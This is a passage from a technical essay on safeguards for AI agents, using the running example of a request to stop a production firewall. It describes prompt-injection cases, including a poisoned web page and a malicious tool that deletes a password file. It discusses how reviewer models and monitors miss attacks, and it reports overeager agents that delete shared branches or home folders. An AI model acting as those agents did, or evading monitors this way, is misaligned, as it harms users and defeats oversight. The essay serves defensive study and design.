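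After NOMOS removed the defects and duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of rules they had written by hand, so the gate was not evaluated against its own rules. The agent used the open model gemma-4-26B.

| | Changes made | Violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 39.2% |
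| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 47.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 52.4% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 50.2% |

On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate but didn't complete fewer tasks. On the retail tasks, it made almost as many changes as without the gate, so inactivity can't explain the drop in violations. More than half of the 40 remaining retail violations were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

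A rule can also pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rules to recordings of an agent running without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An administrator could test new rules for db1 the same way, on a log of past repairs.

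On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, compared with 5.6% for Progent, a system that has a model write a new policy for each task. With NOMOS, completion of attack-free tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The drop was much larger in the part of the benchmark that simulates the chat service Slack, where broadening one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none but lowered attack-free completion from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to act on a name or address it finds in a message, and so do injected instructions. Similarly, a rule on db1 that accepted only addresses the user had typed would block a legitimate request such as "let my colleague in, the address is in the ticket".

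A written policy can also be ambiguous about what a rule requires. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If a customer says yes to three changes at once, a lenient reading is that this confirms all three, and a strict reading is that each change needs a separate answer. Of the changes made without a gate, 66.3% were violations under the strict reading and 36.8% under the lenient one. A person serving the customer can decide case by case, but a gate must be set in advance to one reading and will apply it to every customer.

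## Having a second model or a person decide the risky cases

The Python gate for db1 blocks the agent from stopping firewalld in production, even when an administrator is replacing it with another firewall. The only evidence for her good reason may be her message saying that the new rules are loaded and tested. A programmer could add an exception for migrations, but the gate would then need a way to detect that one is under way, and other good reasons would need their own exceptions.

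Whether stopping the firewall is right depends on what the user wants and what she has the authority to do. A language model can often infer what she wants from the conversation, but it can't verify her authority that way, since anyone can type that they are the administrator. The harness has to supply her verified account and role.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's own incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," and the agent tried to delete every matching branch on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job," and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Both commands would be fine if the user had asked for them. The agents went beyond the request, which a gate can't detect unless it checks the command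 against the request.

### Codex auto-review

OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When it is on, a second Codex agent decides instead of the user whether a command may cross the sandbox's boundary, for instance to contact an unfamiliar server. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed. It doesn't see the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

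Under the policy, the reviewer should block actions that send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for passwords and keys, weaken security broadly or permanently, or risk irreversible damage. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough.

An early version, in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, gave each action a risk score and approved only actions that scored below 80. If the reviewer timed out, failed to start or returned an unreadable answer, the action didn't run. The current version reports timeouts separately and sends the agent a message that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After three denials in a row, the harness ends the agent's turn.

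*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Without auto-review, the agent would have interrupted people 720 times.

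Trębacz and colleagues measured safety mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% covers only running remote code, exposing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included, though they say the reviewer mostly let those cases through because the harm was minor.

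### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code reviews every action except read-only ones, edits inside the project folder, and commands that the user has allowed by rule. It suspends rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every `python` command.

The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding. A separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds injected instructions.

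The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read:

| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, the relevant ones | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Tool outputs, such as web pages and files | Yes, the relevant ones | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes tool outputs because they can contain injected text. Suppose the user of db1 asks why a connection fails, and the agent reads the poisoned forum page and tries to stop firewalld. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's question and the command to turn off the firewall, but not the page, and that is enough for it to block the command. The Codex reviewer may also see the page, so it could recognize the injection, but the page could also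 mislead it.

Because Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, it can't always determine where the agent got a value. For example, if the agent calls `allow_inbound(5432, "192.0.2.15", 30)` and the user never typed that address, the agent could have found it in the colleague's ticket or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it was also shown messages and tool outputs. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

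Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts that the harness checks itself, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command could discard uncommitted work. A harness on db1 could likewise report that db1 is a production server and that this user is its administrator. The reviewer would then have some evidence about authority that did not come from the agent or a web page.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

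Anthropic tested an early version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, on real actions by its employees' agents and on synthetic attempts to send out data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but misses more than twice as many overeager actions. The test included only 52 of these actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer performs as it did here, about 1 in 6 of its blocks would be correct. The same calculation gave 1 in 13 for CARE, which consults a model only for borderline commands.

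In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR," the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

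The db1 case is harder still, because the user did say "turn off the firewall on db1." A reviewer that gives weight to explicit requests, as the Codex reviewer does, helps the administrator with the new firewall, and it can stop an overeager agent or an injected command. It gives much less protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing. Either reviewer might still refuse, because both companies list weakening security among the actions to block, but neither has published a test of this case.

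Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests from the summer in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks Anthropic had seen, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% across seen and unseen attacks combined.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times on each model. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents, because without any reviewer the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none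 to stop. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after it.

### Reviewing system calls instead of commands

A second model and a human reviewer both judge a command before it runs, so they can miss harm that the command hides. For example, an agent might call a tool named `validate_patch`, described as checking the format of a code change. The tool does check the format, but it also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, the file that holds the system's group passwords, even though the call and its output look normal.

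*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reviews the system calls that a tool makes while it runs. The kernel holds each relevant call until AgentBouncer decides whether to allow it. Network connections have to go through a proxy, which decrypts web traffic so that AgentBouncer can check the address and content.

A single coding task produced about 28,000 decisions, far too many for a language model. AgentBouncer therefore takes each request through these steps:

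1. If the model has already decided on the same request during this task, AgentBouncer reuses the answer from a cache.
2. If a profile of common requests covers it, the profile decides. The default profile has 60 entries, all of which allow something, such as running system programs or reading shared libraries.
3. If the model has already approved everything in a folder that contains the file, AgentBouncer allows the request.
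4. Otherwise, it asks the model.

The model was needed for only 7.8 decisions per task on average. It reads the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request, then judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It rejects unsafe requests however necessary they seem, and the less necessary a request is, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. For example, an agent may write to `~/.bashrc`, whose commands run whenever the user opens a shell, if it has to add a folder to the search path. It may not do so when correcting a README file, because that task doesn't require the write and an attacker could misuse it.

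Joos and Pradel tested this on 340 attacks that ran alongside ordinary programming tasks. They hid the attacks in the task description, in a malicious tool, in a script on the machine or in the code's own tests. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the reviewer. The results included these:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
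| Llama Guard: a model that checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel: a model that reacts after each event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% |

In the `validate_patch` example, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and the agent still finished its task. AgentSentinel also identified the deletion as harmful, but it ended the process only after the file was gone. Llama Guard stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it blocked so much legitimate work that the agent achieved almost nothing.

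The last row is weak evidence that fixed rules can't do the job, because the profile was not meant to work alone. Without the model, it even prevented the agent from saving changes to the code. A rule that allows writing in the workspace, as the Codex sandbox does by default, would probably recover many of the lost tasks.

About 3.4% of harmless tool calls had at least one request blocked, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because many programs can continue when they can't open a particular file. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost a third of a cent more.

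Most of the 36 successful attacks involved an action that looks harmless on its own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five wrote malicious code to `~/.bashrc`. The model could see which file they were changing but not what they were writing to it.

AgentBouncer would have a similar difficulty on db1. `systemctl` stops the firewall by sending a message to systemd, the program that manages services. It connects to systemd in the same way to check a service's status, so the connection doesn't distinguish the two, and the model would have to rely on the text of the tool call.

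### A small model trained to recognize dangerous text

General-purpose models take seconds to review an action. The model in AgentBouncer needed 3.3 seconds per decision. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes small models, trained only to recognize security risks, that can classify a text in about 50 milliseconds. They sort risks into seven categories. Five apply to what the user or another source sends to the agent:

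- prompt injection and jailbreaks;
- malicious code and cyberattacks;
- theft of sensitive information;
- dangerous operations and misuse of tools;
- requests that waste computing resources.

Two apply to what the agent writes, namely dangerous commands or instructions, and leaked passwords and keys. These categories contain 185 specific risks.

Requests to stop a firewall and requests to inspect one share many words, so a classifier that relies on wording might block both. To avoid this, the SingGuard team trained its model on pairs of similar texts, one harmful and one harmless. "Stop firewalld on db1" and "show whether firewalld is running on db1" would make such a pair.

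All four models scored an F1 of at least 94% on the team's own tests, which cover 133 languages. On examples adapted from other researchers' tests, the largest model scored 91.29%. Nearly half the requests in the team's own test were harmful. If a model with an F1 of 94% on that test let through as many harmful requests as it blocked harmless ones, it would block about 5% of the harmless requests, which is a lot for an agent that handles hundreds a day.

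The SingGuard models also read only one message at a time. They can recognise a request to stop a firewall, but they can't determine whether db1 is a test machine, what the user said earlier or who the user is. They are useful as a quick first filter, but they can't judge intent and authority, which was the reason for adding a second model.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A reviewer can fail in the same ways as the agent. In OpenAI's own red-team tests, Codex auto-review sometimes approved commands after misleading input. In AgentBouncer's tests, 14.1% of attacks succeeded when the injected text was in the task description, which the reviewer reads, compared with 7.1% when the text was elsewhere.

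The agent and the reviewer may also have learned the same errors. Vaughan (2026) notes that the Codex reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent, and infers from data on AI code reviews that the two may miss the same problems. He suggests having a different company's product review finished code as well. The inference is plausible, but commenting on code is a different task from approving a command. Joos and Pradel's experiments don't settle the question either, because each used one model for both roles. The tests of SingGuard have a related weakness, because two of the seven models that voted on the correct labels had also checked the training data.

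A second copy of the same model can still help as a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat the sandbox as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. The reviewer is therefore most useful against haste and overreach, and less useful against a false belief that both models hold, such as that stopping firewalld is a normal step in fixing a database connection. A model that deliberately hid its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the Codex reviewer doesn't check actions.

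### How often people catch a dangerous command

A person knows things that aren't in the transcript, for example that the finance department is running its monthly accounts on db1 this afternoon, but it is hard to get that person to read the request.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands.

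Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study, for which it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught 6 that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

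The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and an administrator would probably be more careful on her own server. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. However, the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

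Constant prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted a user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary folder. This happened most often in sessions with full access and no sandbox or auto-review.

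Despite its own results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is reasonable if they see few such requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users surely just prefer a different plan, but the difference suggests that people read requests that are rare and worth their time. On db1, a person should probably see requests to stop the firewall but never requests to read a log file.

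### What an approval should cover

Codex lets a user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second choice means fewer prompts, but a user who approves a PostgreSQL restart now could also be approving one during tonight's backup. NVIDIA's red team wants separate approval for each action that crosses the sandbox boundary.

An approval should apply to one exact action, including the machine and every argument. Approving port 5432 for 192.0.2.15 shouldn't also approve port 22. If the action runs a script, the approval should include a fingerprint of the file, or the agent could edit the script after the user has read it and run the new version under the same approval.

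It should also work only once and expire after a few minutes, because db1 changes. Codex comes close to this when a user overrules its reviewer. The override covers only the exact action the reviewer denied and allows one retry in the same context. The retry goes through review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The agent must not be able to produce the confirmation itself. If the harness accepts the word "yes" in a terminal that the agent can type into, the agent can approve its own request. The same danger exists on a desktop. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes an agent that operates Windows programs by clicking and typing in their visible controls, and that requires explicit confirmation before it sends an email, deletes data or presses a destructive key combination. Such an agent can click any button it can find, so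 the confirmation has to appear where the agent can't reach it, such as on the user's phone or in a window that belongs to another account.

The harness can store an approval as a signed record:

```
machine     db1
user        ann
action      allow_inbound
arguments   5432, 192.0.2.15, 30
uses        1
expires     14:07:00
number      4f9c21
signature   (made with a key that the agent cannot read)
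```

Before it runs the function, the harness checks the signature, compares the record with the call, and confirms that the approval hasn't expired and its number hasn't been used. If the agent changes 5432 to 22 in the call, the call no longer matches the record. If it changes the record too, the signature no longer matches the record.

The approval also depends on what the user sees. Suppose the policy on db1 lets a person approve stopping the firewall. A bad screen could look like this:

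```
The assistant needs to run a command to fix
your database connection.

    sudo systemctl stop firewalld

[ Allow ]   [ Always allow ]   [ Cancel ]
```

The agent wrote the first sentence, which assumes that the command will work. Nothing on the screen names the server or explains what the command exposes, and "Always allow" is as easy to click as "Allow." A better version would be:

```
Stop the firewall on db1 (PRODUCTION)?

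Command      sudo systemctl stop firewalld
You asked    "turn off the firewall on db1"  (14:01)
Exposes      6 services, 2 of them without a password
To undo      Restart firewalld. 1 unsaved rule will be lost.
             Nobody can recall data copied in the meantime.
Cause        No test shows that the firewall is at fault.
Valid        Once, until 14:07

[ Keep the firewall on ]
[ Open port 5432 to 192.0.2.15 only ]

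To stop the firewall, type the server's name: ________
```

The harness fills in these lines from the system, so neither the agent nor a forum page can change the wording. The user can see from the quotation whether the request is really his. If the idea had come from a web page, that line would show which page. Typing "db1" takes a few seconds and makes it harder to approve out of habit, while the narrower option needs one click. But if the same screen appeared forty times a day, people would learn to type "db1" without reading it.

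### Full Disk Access on a Mac

Apple has long deliberately made one very broad macOS permission, Full Disk Access, somewhat harder to grant. An application with this permission can read private data that macOS keeps from most applications, including the user's mail, messages and backups. The user has to turn it on for that application in the system settings, which takes more effort than clicking a button in a pop-up. In October 2026, Apple announced new controls intended to make this choice more deliberate, and they were in beta in November.

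Friction of this kind affects only the decision to grant access. Full Disk Access applies to an application, not to a task, so an agent that needs one old email can also read all the others. If the user grants it to the Mac's Terminal app, the commands an agent runs there get it too. The permission also doesn't control where the data goes. An agent that follows an injected instruction has the same access as one that does what its owner asked, and it can upload the mail unless a sandbox or a network rule prevents it.

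## What should follow a blocked request

Suppose the gate on db1 has denied `sudo systemctl stop firewalld`. The firewall is still running, and the colleague at 192.0.2.15 still can't connect. Even engineers who accept the denial disagree about what should happen next. The agent can stop and report the refusal, it can propose a safer action that serves the same purpose, or the harness can carry out the request in a reversible form.

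Stopping is the easiest response to build and predict. Nothing else runs, so a wrong guess about the user's purpose can't do damage, and if instructions on a forum page have hijacked the session, the attacker can no longer use the agent. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard from Meta, ends the agent's task when it detects an injection or finds that the agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's request. But the user still has a problem, and he may run the command he thinks will solve it himself.

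A safer action can solve the problem because the user wants a working connection and doesn't care about firewalld itself. However, the agent has to infer that purpose correctly, and the safer action may also be enough for an attacker.

The case for undo is that people can often judge a result more easily than a command. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, compare this to baking, where you learn more by tasting the cake than by checking the recipe. They concede that an audit report is different, because the process may matter more than the result.

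### The db1 case from start to finish

The gate returns a reason with its denial, as the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues did. Here the reason is that the firewall stays on in production and that `allow_inbound` can open a single port. The agent tells the user this and asks why he needs the firewall off. He answers that a colleague can't reach PostgreSQL from 192.0.2.15.

The agent then needs the exact error from the colleague's machine. It can't reproduce the error on db1, because traffic that a machine sends to itself doesn't meet the rules for outside addresses. The wording of the error narrows down the cause:

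| What the colleague sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "No route to host" | A firewall is rejecting the connection, which is what firewalld does by default |
| No answer until the attempt times out | A firewall is silently dropping the packets, perhaps one between the two machines |
| "Connection refused" | Nothing is listening on that port, or PostgreSQL accepts only local connections |
| "no pg_hba.conf entry for host" | The connection reached PostgreSQL, whose own list of addresses doesn't include this one |
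| "password authentication failed" | The connection works and the login is wrong |

Suppose the colleague sees "No route to host." The agent reads the firewall's rules and finds none for port 5432. It also reads PostgreSQL's settings, which allow connections from the office network. The firewall on db1 is now the likely cause, although another firewall on the path could send the same reply.

The agent proposes one rule that lets 192.0.2.15 reach port 5432 for 30 minutes. The user confirms that the address is his colleague's, and the agent calls `allow_inbound`. The expiry time also helps because many offices assign addresses automatically, so 192.0.2.15 could belong to a different machine next week.

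The colleague tries again and gets through. The agent's last message could look like this:

```
You asked for   turn off the firewall on db1
Not done        The firewall is still on.
Done            Opened port 5432 to 192.0.2.15 at 14:09.
Ends            14:39. New connections will fail after that.
Tested          192.0.2.15 logged in to PostgreSQL at 14:11.
Not tested      Whether the colleague's reports run correctly.
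For later       If your colleague needs regular access, an
                administrator should add a permanent rule.
```

Without the fourth line, the same fault would return at 14:39 and the user wouldn't know why. It might also take longer to appear, because firewalld normally lets open connections continue after the rule has gone. The colleague could work until five o'clock, disconnect and be unable to reconnect the next morning.

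The firewall may not have been the cause. If the colleague sees "Connection refused" and PostgreSQL accepts only local connections, the administrator has to change the setting `listen_addresses` and restart PostgreSQL, which interrupts everyone who is using the database. If the error mentions `pg_hba.conf`, she only has to add one line to that file and tell PostgreSQL to reload it, which interrupts nobody:

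```
host   reports   tom   192.0.2.15/32   scram-sha-256
```

This line lets the user `tom` log in to the database `reports` with a password from one address. The agent's five functions can read PostgreSQL's settings but not change them, so the agent gives the line to the administrator and explains where it belongs. The agent shouldn't also open the firewall just in case, because that would expose the database a little more without helping anyone.

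Both the firewall and PostgreSQL may be at fault. In that case, the colleague gets a different error after the rule takes effect, and the agent has to go back to the table. If nobody can repair PostgreSQL that afternoon, the agent should remove the rule instead of waiting for it to expire.

The user may still want the firewall off, perhaps because he suspects that several rules interfere with each other and wants to eliminate them all as the cause. The policy forbids turning it off on the production server, so the agent should tell him that an administrator can make the change outside the agent. It shouldn't keep rephrasing its offer of the single rule.

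If the policy allows the action after an approval, for instance on a test machine, the approval should cover one exact command, as described for risky cases earlier. The harness can also schedule the firewall's return before it stops anything:

```
sudo systemd-run --on-active=10m systemctl start firewalld
sudo systemctl stop firewalld
```

The agent should schedule the restart before stopping the firewall, so that systemd still starts the firewall after ten minutes if the agent crashes. In the opposite order, a crash between the two commands would leave the firewall off until somebody noticed. The harness should save a copy of the current rules before either command runs and check after ten minutes that the firewall is running.

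### Changes that revert unless somebody confirms them

Network administrators have long used timers like this, mainly because they can lock themselves out. An administrator who changes a server's network settings over a remote connection may cut that connection, and then she can't log in to correct the mistake. If the server is in another city, somebody has to drive there. With a timer, the machine restores the old settings automatically unless she confirms the new ones in time.

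Several tools do this or something close to it:

| Tool | What it changes | Usual wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `netplan try` | Network interfaces, addresses and routes, mostly on Ubuntu Linux | 120 seconds | The old settings return |
| `iptables-apply` | The rules of iptables, an older Linux firewall tool | 10 seconds | The old rules return |
| `commit confirmed` | The whole configuration of a Juniper router or switch | 10 minutes | The old configuration returns |
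| `firewall-cmd --timeout` | One firewalld rule | Chosen by the administrator | The rule ends, and no answer can keep it |

To use `netplan try`, the administrator edits the configuration file and runs the command. Netplan applies the new settings, then restores the old ones after two minutes unless she presses Enter. If the change has cut off her connection, she can't press Enter, so the old settings return. Juniper's version works the same way, except that she confirms by entering `commit` again.

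The prompt in `iptables-apply` asks whether the user can open new connections to the machine. A session that is already open may survive rules that would block the next one, so being able to type in it doesn't prove that the user could reconnect.

An agent can easily defeat this test. If the harness runs on db1 and answers the prompt there, the test passes even when no other machine can reach db1. The confirmation should require a new connection from another machine, or come from a person who has just made one.

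Confirmation is also a poor safeguard for changes that weaken a protection. Stopping the firewall doesn't lock anyone out, so the administrator will always be able to confirm, and once she does, the weakness becomes permanent. The firewalld timeout suits this case better because the opening closes unless somebody renews it. `firewall-cmd` doesn't allow `--timeout` to be combined with `--permanent`, the option that saves a rule permanently.

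### Experiments on steering the agent

Three research groups have tested agents that receive guidance about a risky action, but none set out to compare blocking the action alone with blocking it and offering an alternative. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) come closest in *ToolSafe*. They trained a guard model that reads the user's request, the task history and the next tool call. The model writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injection and whether the call is safe.

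In the design they propose, the guard's output goes back to the agent, which continues with the task. For comparison, they put the same guard into LlamaFirewall, which ends the task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results on AgentDojo and on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), were these:

| | No guard | End the task | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
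| AgentDojo, user's tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB with an attack in the prompt, successful attacks | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| ASB with an attack in the prompt, user's tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB with an attack in tool output, successful attacks | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| ASB with an attack in tool output, user's tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Returning feedback let slightly more attacks through, but the agent completed more of the user's tasks, including twice as many on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figures are more convincing because the guard's training data included other parts of ASB.

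The version that ends the task also had PromptGuard2, a filter for injected text. Any false alarm from that filter would have ended a legitimate task, so the filter may account for some of the difference.

Feedback did not help when the user was malicious. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the agent refused 96.6% of requests when the guard could end the task and 94.3% when it returned feedback. This makes sense, since a request for help with fraud usually has no useful safer version.

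Mou and colleagues also varied what the feedback contained, this time with the open model Qwen2.5-14B as the agent. Attacks hidden in tool output succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the guard's full output and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. The agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks when it received only the rating (52.5% instead of 58.1%).

The explanation evidently matters, but the result also exposes a weakness in the design. The guard adds its opinion to the agent's context, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't fully consider it. On db1, the gate should keep denying `stop firewalld` regardless of how the agent responds to the explanation.

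The usefulness of feedback also depends on the guard's accuracy. When ShieldAgent, an older guard that flags many harmless calls on AgentDojo, replaced the paper's own guard, GPT-4o completed 24.9% of the benchmark's tasks, slightly fewer than with no guard.

In these tests, the agent had to find its own way forward after the warning, because the guard didn't name a safer action. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, search for one. They are concerned with agents that cause harm by pursuing a goal too hard, without any attacker. Their method has four steps:

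1. Before the task, the model lists a few safety constraints, such as "do not delete protected files."
2. At each step, it proposes several possible actions.
3. GPT-4o rates them for safety. The model then combines good candidates into new ones and rewrites poor ones.
4. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

They tested this on ToolEmu, where a language model plays the part of the tools, so no real system was at risk. GPT-4 judged how often the agent did something unsafe:

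| Agent | Unsafe runs, plain | Unsafe runs, LCO | Helpfulness, plain | Helpfulness, LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 7.0% | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% | 7.0% | 7.57 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 4.2% | 6.69 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 6.22 | 6.36 |

Unsafe runs fell by about two thirds or more, and helpfulness hardly changed. The exact rates are doubtful because another table in the paper lists different rates for LCO, 0.7% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with GPT-3.5, without explanation.

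It's also unclear how much the search for alternatives contributes. In that other table, GPT-4 is at 2.1% when it only lists constraints without searching, so the search accounts for a small part of the improvement. With GPT-3.5, a simple prompt that puts safety first did as well as LCO on unsafe runs in the main test and scored higher on helpfulness, at 8.41. A search with five starting candidates took 12.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the plain agent.

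A method that had the agent check its own actions and retry after an unsafe one matched LCO's 7.0% with GPT-4, but its helpfulness was only 4.17. This is weak evidence that a well-chosen substitute works better than repeated rejection, because the two methods differ in many other ways and Wan and colleagues didn't test a version that simply blocks.

The third experiment is about refusals more than alternatives. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent draws a diagram before it acts. The diagram shows the agent's possible decisions, outside circumstances, and good and bad outcomes, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent consults the diagram at each step and can add new risks it discovers.

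The instruction to turn risky commands into safer alternatives is in the prompt they compared their method with, not in their own. They ran both on RedCode-Exec, which has 4,050 cases of harmful code. For GPT-4o, the outcomes were these, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Prompt | Refused | Harm succeeded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.8% | 69.9% | 12.4% |
| Asks for safer alternatives | 30.8% | 54.2% | 15.0% |
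| Diagram | 46.9% | 41.8% | 11.3% |

The last column includes both cases where the agent ran a harmless substitute and cases where its command failed. Asking GPT-4o for safer alternatives raised the share in that column by less than 3 percentage points and the share of refusals by 13, so the model seems to have responded mostly by refusing. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share in the last column rose from 15.9% to 28.3%, so that model may have substituted more often.

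Some benchmarks can't measure whether an agent finds a safer alternative. In MobileSafetyBench, which Hahm and colleagues used to test agents that operate a phone, a run ends when the agent refuses or asks for the user's consent. An agent that would have found a safe solution after hearing the user's answer therefore gets the same result as one that gave up.

### Undo as part of the design

If an agent can reverse its actions, fewer of them need to be refused. GoEX is a program that runs a model's actions and lets the user decide afterwards whether to keep them. Patil and colleagues argue that a container works poorly when the user wants to change the machine itself. The bubblewrap sandbox had this problem on db1. Isolation also can't show that the final state is the one the user wanted.

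GoEX can undo an action by having the model write a second action that reverses it, or by saving the earlier state and restoring it.

An opposite action uses few resources, but it may be wrong. To undo sending a chat message, the program has to know which messages to delete and how many. On db1, the opposite of `allow_inbound` has to remove the exact rule that the agent added and leave a similar one from last month alone. GoEX first tests a database action and its opposite on a small copy of the database, but the model writes that copy too, so the test can contain the same mistake.

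Keeping the earlier state is more reliable. For databases, GoEX uses a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole until someone makes them final. Other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. For files, GoEX uses Git, which covers only the folder where someone has set it up. Neither method covers firewall rules or running services.

If an action can't be undone, GoEX relies on damage confinement, Patil and colleagues' term for limiting the worst that can happen. For example, an email assistant might have permission to read messages but not to send them. Their own implementation is crude. It looks for a service's name in the user's request and hands over only that service's login. They describe the design but don't measure how often an undo works.

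*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command shell that takes requests in ordinary language and would make changes to files easier to undo. Its design starts from the overlay, a layer that container software uses to keep a program's changes separate from the real files. A user can discard the changes at any time before accepting them but can't undo them afterward, and other programs can't see the changes until the user accepts them.

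NaSh reverses the arrangement by letting a command change the real files at once and saving the old versions. The user can work with the result for days and still restore the old files, as long as there is disk space for them. The shell would also list every file that a command added, changed or deleted, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account.

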